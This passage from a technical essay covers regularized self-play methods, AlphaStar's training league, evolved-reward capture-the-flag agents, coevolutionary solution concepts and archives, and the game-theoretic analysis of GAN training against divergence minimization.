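where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The learner is now optimizing a compromise between winning and staying close to $\rho_t$. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, compares three choices of reference:

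- Magnetic mirror descent keeps the reference fixed, for example at uniform play. The last policy converges, but to a compromise between the equilibrium and the reference, unless the penalty gradually shrinks to zero.
- R-NaD, or regularized Nash dynamics, uses a snapshot of the learner and replaces it every $K$ steps. DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego, used this method.
- GARIP uses the running average of the learner's own past policies.

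The disc game shows why an average is a sensible choice. A learning step of size 0.1 multiplies the learner's distance from the centre by about 1.005. Moving 2% of the way towards the centre after each step reduces that factor to about 0.985, so the learner spirals inwards instead of outwards. The centre's location isn't available to the learner, but the average of a circling path lies close to it.

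For games given as explicit payoff tables, Savcı proves that GARIP's last policy converges if it starts near an equilibrium that uses every action. Convergence from any starting point is a conjecture, and it requires a weak pull. If the pull is strong, the policy and its average can match before either reaches equilibrium, and then learning stalls.

In experiments on such tables, Savcı measured how much the two players could gain in total by switching to best responses. The worst possible total in rock-paper-scissors is 2. After 5,000 steps, it was 1.999 for plain self-play and 0.0003 for GARIP. Magnetic mirror descent scored 0.0000, presumably because its uniform reference was already the equilibrium. On random games with ten actions per player, magnetic mirror descent scored 0.12, R-NaD 0.094 and GARIP 0.003. These results are for default settings, and Savcı reports that R-NaD does about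 as well as GARIP when tuned.

No theorem covers the neural-network versions, in which GARIP's learner also trains against the average opponent. To test them, Savcı froze each final network and trained a fresh opponent to beat it:

| Training method | Fresh opponent's win rate, Connect Four | Fresh opponent's win rate, Animal Shogi |
|---|---|---|
| GARIP | 43% | 43% |
| R-NaD | 44% | 52% |
| Magnetic mirror descent | 76% | 87% |
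| Plain self-play | 79% | 25% |
| Fictitious self-play | 86% | 58% |

The Connect Four results fit the theory. Fictitious self-play makes the average of its policies hard to exploit, but Savcı tested the last network, which was the easiest to beat. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, plain self-play did best, and its network beat GARIP's 59% to 40% in direct play. Savcı's explanation is that self-play doesn't cycle in this game, so a pull towards older policies only hinders learning. The preprint has a single author, and each board-game figure averages eight runs. A low win rate for the fresh opponent also shows only that this opponent, with limited training, failed to find a weakness.

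### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, from 2019, combined several of these schemes on a scale that few projects could afford. Its networks first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Twelve of them then trained for 44 days in what Vinyals and colleagues call a league, a growing pool of frozen copies that reached almost 900 players. There were three kinds of learner:

| Learner | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Return to the imitation network |
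|---|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | At regular intervals | Never |
| 3 main exploiters | Current main agents, or older versions of them if it wins under 20% of games | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | Every time |
| 6 league exploiters | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | With 25% probability |

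StarCraft players choose one of three races, each with different units, and the league trained one main agent for each race. The league used prioritized weights when it drew opponents from past players, but not when it matched agents against the current main agents.

All twelve agents received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so a main exploiter had the same reward for winning as a main agent. It became a specialist because of the opponents it played. Vinyals and colleagues expected exploiters to find strategies that work against their targets but may be weak against others, exposing weaknesses for the main agents to fix. Results among agents of one race show the difference between exploiters and main agents. Counting only win rates of at least 70%, about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles included at least one exploiter, while only about 200 involved main agents alone.

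Besides rewarding wins, AlphaStar's training penalised every learner for departing from the imitation network's choices. In some games, it also gave main agents extra reward for following a build order (the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units) taken from a human game. Without any human data, the rating in the cut-down experiments fell from 1540 to 149. AlphaStar's style of play therefore reflects human habits as well as the pressure to win, and behaviour that looks like a preference may have come from either.

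The exploiters made the main agents stronger. In the scaled-down experiments, main agents trained without exploiters were rated 1540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. In the full league, the main exploiters did worse as training went on, which suggests the main agents became harder to exploit.

Vinyals and colleagues deployed only the three main agents, one network per race, on the public online ladder, without the exploiters or a mixture over the league. The final versions reached ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, above 99.8% of ranked human players. The agents played under anonymous accounts, and the ladder's matchmaking system chose their opponents. Vinyals and colleagues caution that this evaluation doesn't directly measure how exploitable the agents are under repeated play. The ratings are therefore good evidence of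 strong average performance against people who didn't know they were playing one of the agents, but much weaker evidence about the worst case.

An earlier version won all ten games against two professionals in December 2018. The professionals reportedly faced a different agent in each game, so a player who prepared a counter to the first agent met a different strategy in the second game. This was closer to deploying a mixture, although the agents reportedly weren't drawn with the equilibrium probabilities.

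### Capture the flag with evolved rewards

AlphaStar's designers chose its rewards by hand, whereas the capture-the-flag agents in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* developed theirs during training. Thirty agents trained together, and each played with and against others from this population, preferably those of similar skill. A match lasted five minutes and involved thousands of actions, so an agent could learn little from the final result alone about which actions had helped.

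The solution was to train at two levels. The game awards points for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, which sends that player back to base. Each agent $p$ had its own weights $\mathbf{w}_p$, which turned these points into an internal reward. Reinforcement learning adjusted the agent's network to maximize

$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{w}_p(\rho_{p,t})\Big],$$

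where $\rho_{p,t}$ stands for the points agent $p$ receives at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is a factor that makes later rewards count for less. The outer objective, $J_{\text{outer}}$, was the probability that the agent's team won. To raise it, the training program replaced agents that did badly with mutated copies of better ones, and the copies inherited slightly altered reward weights.

Early in training, agents received a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. This reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag both doubled. Midway through training, agents began following their teammates and then mostly stopped. Towards the end, they defended their home base more often.

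Agents trained only on match results learned nothing. Agents with hand-tuned rewards improved but levelled off below strong human players, while agents with evolved rewards clearly surpassed those players. The comparison may not isolate the effect of evolving the rewards, though, because the paper's baselines also differed in other ways. For instance, one combined hand-tuned rewards with ordinary self-play.

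The finished agents were hard to beat even with practice. Two professional games testers played a fixed pair of them for twelve hours and were still winning only 25% of games by the end.

It's hard to say what such an agent's goal is. Its network learned from events that tend to lead to victory, while victory only determined which agents and reward weights survived. An agent might have learned to pursue winning or, like the CoinRun agent, something that usually went with it, in this case tags and flags. These goals no longer coincide when a team leads by ten captures with a few seconds left, because tagging one more opponent still earns internal reward but can't affect the result. A high win rate doesn't distinguish between them, because selection would favour both kinds of agent as long as tags and flags usually lead to wins.

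### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The schemes in recent papers are often simpler than AlphaStar's. Savcı writes that deep reinforcement learning now keeps the last network rather than an average, which is why so much of the theory has turned to methods whose last policy converges. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026), which belongs to this line of work, uses the reference policy to choose among equilibria, such as the nine it compares for Kuhn poker.

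Some researchers also still train a policy against a mix of its latest and older copies. Rho and colleagues (2026) favour the newest copy, and their scheme resembles the mix of opponents AlphaStar's main agents faced, without the exploiters. Because the pool contains only the learner's own past copies, training will not correct a weakness that none of them could exploit.

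## What counts as a solution when agents are evolved against each other?

Researchers who evolve programs have studied this problem since the early 1990s. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores each one, discards the low scorers, and replaces them with randomly altered copies of the rest. In a coevolutionary algorithm, the scores come from interactions with other individuals that are also evolving. *Coevolutionary Principles* (Popovici, Bucci and colleagues, 2012) describes this as an approach to problems where nobody has a function that evaluates a candidate in isolation. *The challenge of accurate evaluation*, an overview by Edwin de Jong, treats self-play as a special case of coevolution.

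Daniel Hillis had an early success with sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. Ordinary evolution gave him poor networks, so he also evolved a population of lists to test them, as Cartlidge (2004) recounts in *Rules of Engagement*. The best resulting network needed only one more comparison than the best one known.

Hillis knew he wanted a network that sorts every list, but in many problems no candidate does best on every test. Service (2008), in *Co-optimization*, coevolved ways of protecting a power grid together with the faults that might bring it down. One protection scheme may do better against most faults and another against the worst fault, and coevolving schemes and faults doesn't determine which scheme the engineer should prefer.

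### Four solution concepts

Sevan Ficici's 2004 thesis, *Solution Concepts in Coevolutionary Algorithms*, deals with the choice of a solution concept, which is a rule that says which candidates, or combinations of candidates, count as solutions. The designer has to choose one, but the algorithm may search for something else. Service cites earlier theoretical work suggesting that many familiar failures of coevolution come from such mismatches. He also points out that most of this theory doesn't assume evolution, so it also applies to gradient ascent and other search methods.

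Write $g(c, t)$ for the payoff of candidate $c$ against opponent or test $t$. Four common solution concepts are:

- Maximum expected utility selects the candidate with the highest average of $g(c, t)$ over a stated set of opponents.
- The best worst case, or maximin, selects the candidate whose lowest payoff is highest.
- Pareto non-dominance treats each opponent as a separate objective. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and strictly better against at least one. The solution is the set of all candidates that nobody dominates.
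- Nash equilibrium selects a mixture of candidates and a mixture of opponents such that neither side gains by changing alone.

The first two are the two readings of "winning in general" from earlier. All four give different answers in the following game, in which the opponent loses whatever the candidate gains:

| Candidate | Payoff against X | Payoff against Y | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
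| A | 11 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A has the best average and B has the best worst case. Pareto non-dominance rejects only E, which B dominates. In the Nash equilibrium, one side plays C and D half the time each, which earns 4 on average against either X or Y. The opposing side plays X a third of the time and Y two thirds. Against that mix, C and D both average 4, A averages 3.67, B averages 3 and E averages 2, so the first side can't raise its average by switching.

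The equilibrium guarantees an average of 4, while B guarantees only 3. But the higher guarantee requires choosing secretly between C and D for each game. Someone who can deploy only one candidate and wants the best worst-case result should choose B, even though B isn't part of the equilibrium.

In rock-paper-scissors, the three single-move strategies tie on both average payoff against an even mix of opponents and worst-case payoff. The Nash equilibrium is the even mixture of the three. Pareto non-dominance keeps all three, according to *Solution as Set of Maximal Candidates*, a slide on coevolution. Rock can't dominate paper because rock loses to paper, and paper can't dominate rock because paper loses to scissors while rock beats scissors.

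Pareto non-dominance discards the least information, but with many opponents it may rule out very few candidates. One response is to look for a smaller set of objectives. De Jong describes a version of Nim with 144 strategies. After he merged strategies that always produce the same results, six remained for the first player and nine for the second. The nine second-player strategies reduced to two underlying dimensions, and a first-player strategy's position on those two determines its result against all nine.

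### Selecting for something else

Suppose the designer of the five-candidate game wants the candidate with the best worst-case score, and expects evolving opponents to help find it by attacking every weakness. The algorithm keeps whichever candidate scores best against the current opponents, and whichever opponent does best against the current candidates.

If the opponents are all X, the algorithm selects A. The opponents then switch to Y, against which A earns nothing. D is the best reply to Y, so D replaces A, and the opponents switch back to X. The algorithm alternates between A and D indefinitely. It never selects B, the candidate the designer wanted, or C, which makes up half of the equilibrium.

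Each selection step correctly applies maximum expected utility against the opponents present at that moment. This differs from the intended solution concept. It also differs from maximum expected utility over a stated set of opponents, because the opponents keep changing.

### Monotonic solution concepts

Forgetting is part of the trouble here, since an algorithm that stored both X and Y could account for either. In *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, Ficici (2005) asks what happens without forgetting. If an algorithm stores everything it discovers and periodically reports the best solution so far, a solution concept is monotonic when each new solution reported improves on the one it replaces.

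Evolving agents against each other requires a definition of improvement that doesn't rely on knowing the whole game. Ficici's definition, as Service presents it, compares the sets of known individuals in which each solution would qualify. Solution $\alpha$ is preferred to solution $\beta$ if every set in which $\beta$ qualifies is part of a larger set in which $\alpha$ qualifies. This relation has no cycles, so an algorithm can't go from one solution to another and back while improving at both steps.

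The highest average over all known tests can fail this requirement. Suppose there are two candidates, P and Q, and the algorithm discovers pass-or-fail tests one after another:

| Tests known | P passes | Q passes | Reported solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | P |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Q |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | P |

The algorithm discards no information, but it replaces P with Q and later switches back to P. Choosing the candidate with the best worst case has the same defect, because a newly discovered test can push Q's lowest score below P's after Q has replaced P. Ficici shows that the solution concept of the conventional coevolutionary algorithm doesn't guarantee monotonic improvement either.

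Nash equilibrium works better because a failed equilibrium can never qualify again. An equilibrium fails when the algorithm discovers a strategy that one side could gain by switching to, and that strategy then stays in the set of known strategies.

Without monotonicity, a designer can't rely on better memory and more search to improve the reported solution. But even a monotonic solution concept doesn't guarantee steady improvement against all opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, if the search has found only rock and then finds paper, the equilibrium moves from rock to paper, which loses to scissors even though rock would have won.

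### Two archives

A real algorithm can't store everything, so the practical question is what to keep. Nash memory, from 2003, is an archive designed for Nash equilibrium. It holds a mixture of strategies, which is its current answer, and a store of limited size for strategies that the mixture doesn't use. It works as follows:

1. The search proposes a new strategy, which plays against the mixture. If the newcomer doesn't win on average, the algorithm discards it.
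2. If the newcomer wins, the algorithm calculates an equilibrium among the newcomer, the members of the mixture and the strategies in the store.
3. The strategies with positive weight in that equilibrium become the new mixture, and the others go into the store.
4. If the store is over its limit, the algorithm deletes some of its contents.

Suppose the mixture in rock-paper-scissors starts as only rock. Paper is proposed and wins, so the mixture becomes paper and rock goes into the store. Scissors then beats paper, and the equilibrium among all three is one third of each, which no later proposal can beat. Without the store, the algorithm would have deleted rock when paper arrived, and the memory would have cycled like ordinary self-play.

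Nash memory resembles the double oracle method, except that its search only has to find a strategy that beats the mixture, not the best response to it. Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis (2006) note that Nash memory guarantees monotonicity but works only in symmetric games, where both players have the same options. Their paper, *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games*, extends it to asymmetric games.

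MaxSolve, which de Jong introduced in 2005, is an archive for maximum expected utility. When tests are pass-or-fail and equally likely, this means looking for the candidate that passes the most tests. At each update, the algorithm:

1. pools the archived candidates and tests with newly generated ones;
2. counts how many of the tests each candidate passes, and keeps the highest scorers up to a fixed limit;
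3. deletes every test that none of the remaining candidates passes.

Under these rules, the number of tests the best candidate passes can't fall. The current best candidate and all the tests it passes are still in the pool at the next update, so any replacement must pass at least as many. The third step can't reduce the number either, because it deletes only tests that the best candidate fails.

De Jong writes in the abstract that MaxSolve guarantees monotonicity for maximum expected utility. The example of P and Q is consistent with this, because the best number of passes rises from 1 to 2 to 3 as the algorithm finds more tests, even though the reported candidate changes from P to Q and back. If those five tests are all there are, the switch from P to Q replaced a candidate that passes 60% of them with one that passes 40%.

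### The numbers game

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, designed games simple enough to show how coevolution fails. They distinguish a player's perceived performance, which comes from its interactions, from its performance on an external measure. In their best-known game, each player is a pair of numbers. Two players compare the number on which they are closer, and the player with the higher value wins.

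Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, give three players that form a cycle. We can take the sum of the two numbers as the external measure:

| Match | Gap in first number | Gap in second number | Winner | Winner's sum | Loser's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) against (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | (−1, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 0) against (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
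| (2, 1) against (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | (2, 1) | 3 | 0 |

A learner that moves from (2, 1) to (−1, 2) and then to (0, 0) beats its previous version each time, even though the sum of its coordinates falls from 3 to 0.

Such cycles don't always prevent progress. Funes and Pujals analyse an algorithm that keeps one player, mutates it slightly at random, and accepts the mutant if it beats its parent. They prove that in this game the player improves at a constant average speed. If all mutations up to a certain size are equally likely, half of the mutants that beat their parent have a lower sum than the parent. The other half have a higher sum, and their average gain is more than twice the average loss, so the sum rises on average.

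The result changes if the numbers are bounded. For some shapes of the allowed region, the player at one corner beats every other player, so that corner would be the solution under any sensible solution concept. Funes and Pujals prove that the algorithm never settles there. A player near the corner can lose to a neighbour that is slightly better on one number and much worse on the other, so selection keeps moving the player away.

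A coevolutionary algorithm can also lose the information it needs to select, a failure called disengagement. Suppose candidates and tests are single numbers, the higher number wins, and every test is above 50 while every candidate is below 10. All the candidates score zero and all the tests score perfectly, so the algorithm has no basis for selecting a 9 over a 2, or one test over another. Both populations then drift at random, and if most mutations are harmful, both get worse until some candidates can win again.

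Cartlidge's remedy, which he calls reduced virulence, stops rewarding tests for winning as often as possible, because a test that some candidates pass and others fail is more useful to the search than one that nobody passes. He reports that reduced virulence countered disengagement in both simple and complex problems. AlphaStar's $x(1-x)$ weighting has a similar purpose, since it favours opponents that the learner beats about half the time.

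In a mediocre stable state, selection still works but holds the population at a poor solution. Suppose, in the two-number game, that the second number can't exceed 100 and every player has reached that limit. Their first numbers are all at least 10 apart, and a mutation can change either number by at most 1. A mutant that improves only its first number ties with everyone, because the players are closest on the second number, where they are equal. A mutant with a lower second number loses to every player except perhaps its parent. As long as the players stay that far apart, selection keeps the second number at 100 but doesn't favor improvements in the first, however low it is.

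All three failures can occur while the algorithm correctly selects the best scorers, because the scores don't reflect the intended solution concept. Recent work still tries to stabilize selection itself. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) proposes a controller for coevolution with drifting opponents. One of its thresholds depends on the game's scale and equilibrium structure, which designers usually don't know, so the controller adjusts the threshold during the run using a signal it can compute. The signal isn't an exact measure of any game-theoretic quantity, so a stable run could still settle on the wrong solution.

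### When one method beats another on average

Making the solution concept explicit also changes the "no free lunch" theorems about search. Under these theorems, any two search algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems. They apply when an algorithm never samples the same point twice and its score depends only on the values it has sampled.

*Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (Wolpert and Macready, 2005) shows that self-play violates the second assumption. The algorithm uses training games to choose a champion, which then faces an opponent that may make replies not tried in training. The champion's score therefore depends on payoffs the algorithm never sampled, and some algorithms make better use than others of the samples they have.

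Their smallest example has two moves, two possible replies to each, and payoffs of either 1/2 or 1. That gives 16 possible games. Suppose training has tried one reply to each move, and move 1 earned 1/2 while move 2 earned 1. The worst case for move 1 is certainly 1/2. The worst case for move 2 depends on the untested reply and is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1, so it averages 3/4. Picking move 2 therefore does better on average than picking move 1, with no assumption about which games are more likely.

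The advantage also holds against imperfect opponents. Wolpert and Macready consider opponents that know only a quarter, half or three quarters of the payoffs, and move 2 stays ahead by exactly 1/4 in every case.

The choice of training games also affects how well the champion does. Suppose payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the algorithm can play two training games. With no training, a champion's worst-case payoff averages 0.333. Trying one reply to each move raises this to 0.417, and trying both replies to a single move raises it to 0.432. The last method can show that a move is safe against every reply, or rule it out.

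Wolpert and Macready's proof concerns averages, although they sometimes describe one algorithm as superior on all problems. Suppose the possible payoffs are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and training shows 2/3 for move 1 and 1 for move 2. Move 2 is again the better choice on average, but it is the worse choice if the untested reply to it gives 1/3 and the untested reply to move 1 gives 1.

A free lunch requires the final score to depend on payoffs outside the training sample. Wolpert and Macready find that the original no-free-lunch theorem still holds when there is no champion to face a later opponent, as in typical biological coevolution.

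### From the search's target to the agent's goal

A solution concept specifies what a search should find, so we can use it to check whether the search has succeeded. It ranks candidates only by their results, regardless of how they get them. For example, the Pareto solution to rock-paper-scissors includes a player that always chooses rock. An algorithm could implement that solution concept perfectly and return this player, which would keep choosing rock even while losing every round to paper.

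## Does the generator in a generative adversarial network minimize a divergence?

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that are trained together. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator receives real and generated samples and outputs the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to classify samples correctly, and the generator to produce samples that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

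The generator is therefore a learner whose opponent keeps changing. Unlike a game-playing agent, it also has a target that doesn't depend on any opponent, which is to match the probability distribution of the real data. A divergence measures how far the generator's distribution is from the data's, and it equals zero only when the two match. If GAN training minimizes a divergence, training against a shifting opponent can amount to optimizing one fixed quantity. However, the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs describes training as a game, not an optimization problem, because each network's loss depends on parameters that only the other network can change.

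### The original derivation

Write $p$ for the distribution of the real data, $q$ for the generator's distribution, and $D(x)$ for the probability that the discriminator gives to $x$ being real. The payoff is

$$V(D, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\log(1 - D(x))].$$

Updates to the discriminator raise $V$, and updates to the generator lower it. For a fixed generator, we can find the best discriminator one sample at a time. The value of $D(x)$ affects only $p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1 - D(x))$, which is highest at

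$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}.$$

Suppose half the real pictures show cats and half show dogs, while 80% of the generator's pictures show cats. If all cat pictures look alike and so do all dog pictures, the best discriminator gives a cat picture a probability of 0.5/1.3, or about 0.38, of being real. It gives a dog picture 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

Now substitute $D^*$ into $V$, and write $m = (p+q)/2$ for the even mixture of the two distributions. Since $p + q = 2m$, each of the two logarithms contributes $-\log 2$, which leaves

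$$\max_D V = -\log 4 + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p, q).$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m)$ is the average of $\log(p/m)$ over samples from $p$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, is the average of the two KL terms. It is zero when the distributions match and reaches its maximum of $\log 2$, about 0.69, when they don't overlap. In the example $\max_D V$ is −1.285 and $-\log 4$ is −1.386, so the JSD is half the difference, about 0.05.

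The formula no longer contains the discriminator, so it is a fixed function of the generator alone. It gives the generator's worst-case payoff, which is the payoff after the best possible opponent has replied. This worst case depends only on the generator's distance from the data, as measured by the JSD, just as an agent's worst case in the disc game depended only on its distance from the centre.

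### What practice leaves out

Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator's distribution converges to the data distribution under three strong assumptions: both networks can represent any function they need, the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update, and each update makes a small change directly to $q$. The last assumption matters because $V$ has no false minima where training could get stuck as a function of $q$, but it may have many as a function of the generator's weights.

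Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that practice differs from the theory. Training the discriminator to its optimum before each generator update would take too much computation, and with limited data the discriminator would overfit. In their experiments, they updated the discriminator only once per generator update. Real generators can also represent only a limited family of distributions.

Practitioners usually change the generator's loss as well. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognizes generated samples and gives them probabilities near zero. Under the payoff above, the generator then learns very slowly. If $D = \sigma(s)$, where $s$ is the discriminator's raw score, the slope of $\log(1 - D)$ with respect to $s$ is $-D$, which is $-0.001$ when $D$ is 0.001. Goodfellow and colleagues recommend maximizing $\log D$ for generated samples instead, which has a slope of $1 -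 D$, or 0.999 in this case. This non-saturating loss has the same equilibrium, but the game is no longer zero-sum and the JSD derivation no longer describes the generator's updates.

### When real and generated data don't overlap

The divergence view makes the testable prediction that a generator following the slope of the JSD should fail to learn when its outputs don't overlap the real data. Suppose all the real data sit at the point 0 on a line and the generator always outputs the point $\theta$. The JSD is $\log 2$ whenever $\theta$ isn't 0, no matter how far away it is, so the slope is zero and doesn't show the generator which way to move. Real images may pose the same problem, because they fill only a thin sheet within the space of possible pixel values, and a new generator's outputs fill another sheet that is unlikely to overlap it.

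*Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, 2017) traces this prediction to work by Martin Arjovsky and colleagues, who proposed replacing the JSD with the Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, so in the example it is $|\theta|$.

Fedus and colleagues ran one of Arjovsky's thought experiments as a real experiment. They placed the real data along a straight line in a space of two or more dimensions and trained a generator, which also produced points along a line, to match its position and direction. The discriminator was a small network with one hidden layer, and they updated it five times for each of the generator's 200,000 updates. In a two-dimensional run, the generator's line started parallel to the data's line, so the two didn't overlap and the JSD was flat. Training with the non-saturating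 loss still moved the generator's line onto the data.

The fit got worse in higher dimensions when the learning rate stayed the same, and it was worse with 100 discriminator updates per generator update than with 1, 5 or 10. The second finding partly supports the divergence view, which predicts failure here precisely when the discriminator is close to optimal. The score of a small, half-trained discriminator can't jump abruptly from "fake" to "real" at the line where the data lie, so it changes gradually, giving the generator a direction to move in.

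Fedus and colleagues also trained non-saturating GANs with a penalty on the discriminator's slope, which other researchers had designed for Wasserstein GANs. The penalty made training less sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, on both the artificial lines and three sets of images. Its original justification relied on the Wasserstein distance, so its success in non-saturating GANs suggests that it works by changing how the two networks interact.

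One could reply that these experiments tested the wrong divergence, since the JSD corresponds to the original loss. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020) shows that non-saturating training approximately minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 q \,\|\, p)$ instead. This divergence tends to favour realistic samples over varied ones, which matches what people see in GANs trained this way.

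The reply works for data that overlap slightly. Take two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 10 apart. Their JSD is within a millionth of its maximum, so it is nearly flat. The alternative divergence is about 24 and falls steadily as the curves approach each other. Fedus and colleagues found that the non-saturating loss has a strong gradient for widely separated bell curves. But for the parallel lines, the alternative divergence is infinite at every distance, because the generator produces points that the real data never contain. It therefore has no useful slope either and can't explain why that run succeeded.

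### The generator's step by itself

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *GANs beyond divergence minimization*, objects to the divergence view even when the discriminator is optimal. Each generator update holds the discriminator fixed and changes the generator to raise the discriminator's output for generated samples. If the generator's loss were a divergence, it would be lowest when the discriminator can't distinguish real samples from generated ones and outputs 1/2 everywhere. The usual losses keep falling as the output for generated samples rises above 1/2, and are lowest when it reaches 1.

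In the cats and dogs example, the frozen discriminator gives dog pictures higher scores, so the generator's best response is to produce only dogs. Its JSD is then about 0.22, more than four times the starting value. Goodfellow and colleagues give a related warning that if the generator is trained too much without updating the discriminator, the generator may collapse many different inputs into the same output.

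This objection doesn't refute the original derivation, though. At an optimal discriminator, the slope of the generator's original loss equals the slope of $\max_D V$, so a small enough step down that slope lowers the JSD, even though the frozen loss isn't minimized at the data distribution. In the example, any step that reduces the share of cats from 80% but leaves it above 20% brings the generator closer to the data.

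After that small step the discriminator is no longer optimal, because $D^*$ depends on $q$ and $q$ has changed. Jolicoeur-Martineau considers the defence that retraining the discriminator fixes this each time, so training alternates between overshooting and re-estimating the divergence. This defence applies only to GANs that make many discriminator updates per generator update, and Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that the best face generator of the time made only one.

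Jolicoeur-Martineau also trained generators on losses that are true divergences when the discriminator is optimal. On a simple two-dimensional dataset and on small photographs, most of these losses worked about as well as the standard ones, but no better. So GANs seem to work whether or not the generator's own loss is a divergence.

### A generator that circles its target

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduce the problem to two numbers. All the real data sit at 0 and the generator always outputs $\theta$. The discriminator gives each point $x$ the score $\psi x$, so $\psi$ is its slope. In the simplest version the loss is $\psi\theta$, which the generator's updates lower and the discriminator's updates raise. With very small steps, the two numbers change at the rates

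$$\dot\theta = -\psi, \qquad \dot\psi = \theta.$$

The rate of change of $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ is $2\theta(-\psi) + 2\psi\theta = 0$, so the pair moves round a circle, as in the disc game. The curl test again shows that the updates don't follow the slope of any function. If training starts at $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = 0$, then $\theta = \cos t$ and $\psi = \sin t$. The generator reaches the data after a quarter turn, but the discriminator's slope is then at its steepest and pushes the generator past the data.

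In this example, neither the JSD nor any other divergence can fall throughout the cycle. Any divergence is zero when $\theta$ is 0, because the two distributions match, and it must rise once the generator moves away from 0, because they no longer do.

The generator circles because the discriminator's slope $\psi$ takes time to adjust, not because the discriminator lacks capacity. Mescheder and colleagues show that linear discriminators are as powerful as arbitrary ones in this setting, because with the original loss the best $\psi$ recovers the JSD. With the loss $\psi\theta$ and $\psi$ limited to between −1 and 1, the best $\psi$ gives $|\theta|$, the Wasserstein distance. A generator always trained against the best discriminator would move straight towards the data.

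If both networks update at the same time in finite steps, they spiral outwards, as the learner in the disc game did. If they take turns, they stay on a closed orbit as long as the steps aren't too large. Training with the non-saturating loss converges in continuous time, but extremely slowly.

A gradient penalty charges the discriminator for having a steep slope. Subtracting $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ from the discriminator's objective changes its update to $\dot\psi = \theta - \gamma\psi$. The rate of change of $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ becomes $-2\gamma\psi^2$, which is never positive, and the pair spirals inwards. We can solve these equations exactly to find the generator's distance from the data:

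| Time | No penalty | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| 3.14 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 4.71 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 6.28 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With $\gamma = 1$, the generator still overshoots the data at about time 2.4 and reaches a distance of 0.16 before returning, so its divergence from the data rises for a while. With $\gamma = 2$, the smallest penalty that removes the oscillation, the distance to the data falls throughout training from this starting point. In both cases $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ never rises, but it isn't a divergence because it also depends on the discriminator.

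The penalty works because a generator that already matches the data should receive no gradient from the discriminator, as *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) explains. Without a penalty, nothing reduces that gradient, even if the generator matches the data exactly from the start.

Larger networks show signs of the same behaviour. In *The Numerics of GANs*, Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017) trained a GAN on points from eight small clusters arranged in a ring. With ordinary training, the generator's output jumped from cluster to cluster and hadn't settled after 20,000 steps. Near equilibrium, the updates mostly moved the two networks' parameters around the equilibrium point rather than toward it. Adding a term that shrinks both networks' gradients made training converge smoothly.

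### Divergences that depend on the discriminator

The same 2017 paper defends the divergence view against the objection that real discriminators have limited capacity. If we restrict $D$ to the functions that a given network can represent, the maximum of $V$ over those functions is still a fixed function of the generator. With suitable losses, this function is zero when the generator matches the data. Some researchers call it a neural network divergence.

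The restricted maximum is a divergence only in a weak sense, because it can also be zero when the distributions differ. In the circling example, suppose we save every generator from one full lap and pick one at random for each sample, as in fictitious play. The samples spread out between −1 and 1, but their mean is 0. A discriminator that scores points by $\psi x$ detects only differences in the mean, so on average no choice of $\psi$ separates these samples from the real data at 0. The averaged generator is therefore at equilibrium against straight-line discriminators, even though it copies the data poorly. The restricted maximum also describes training only if the discriminator reaches it before each generator update.

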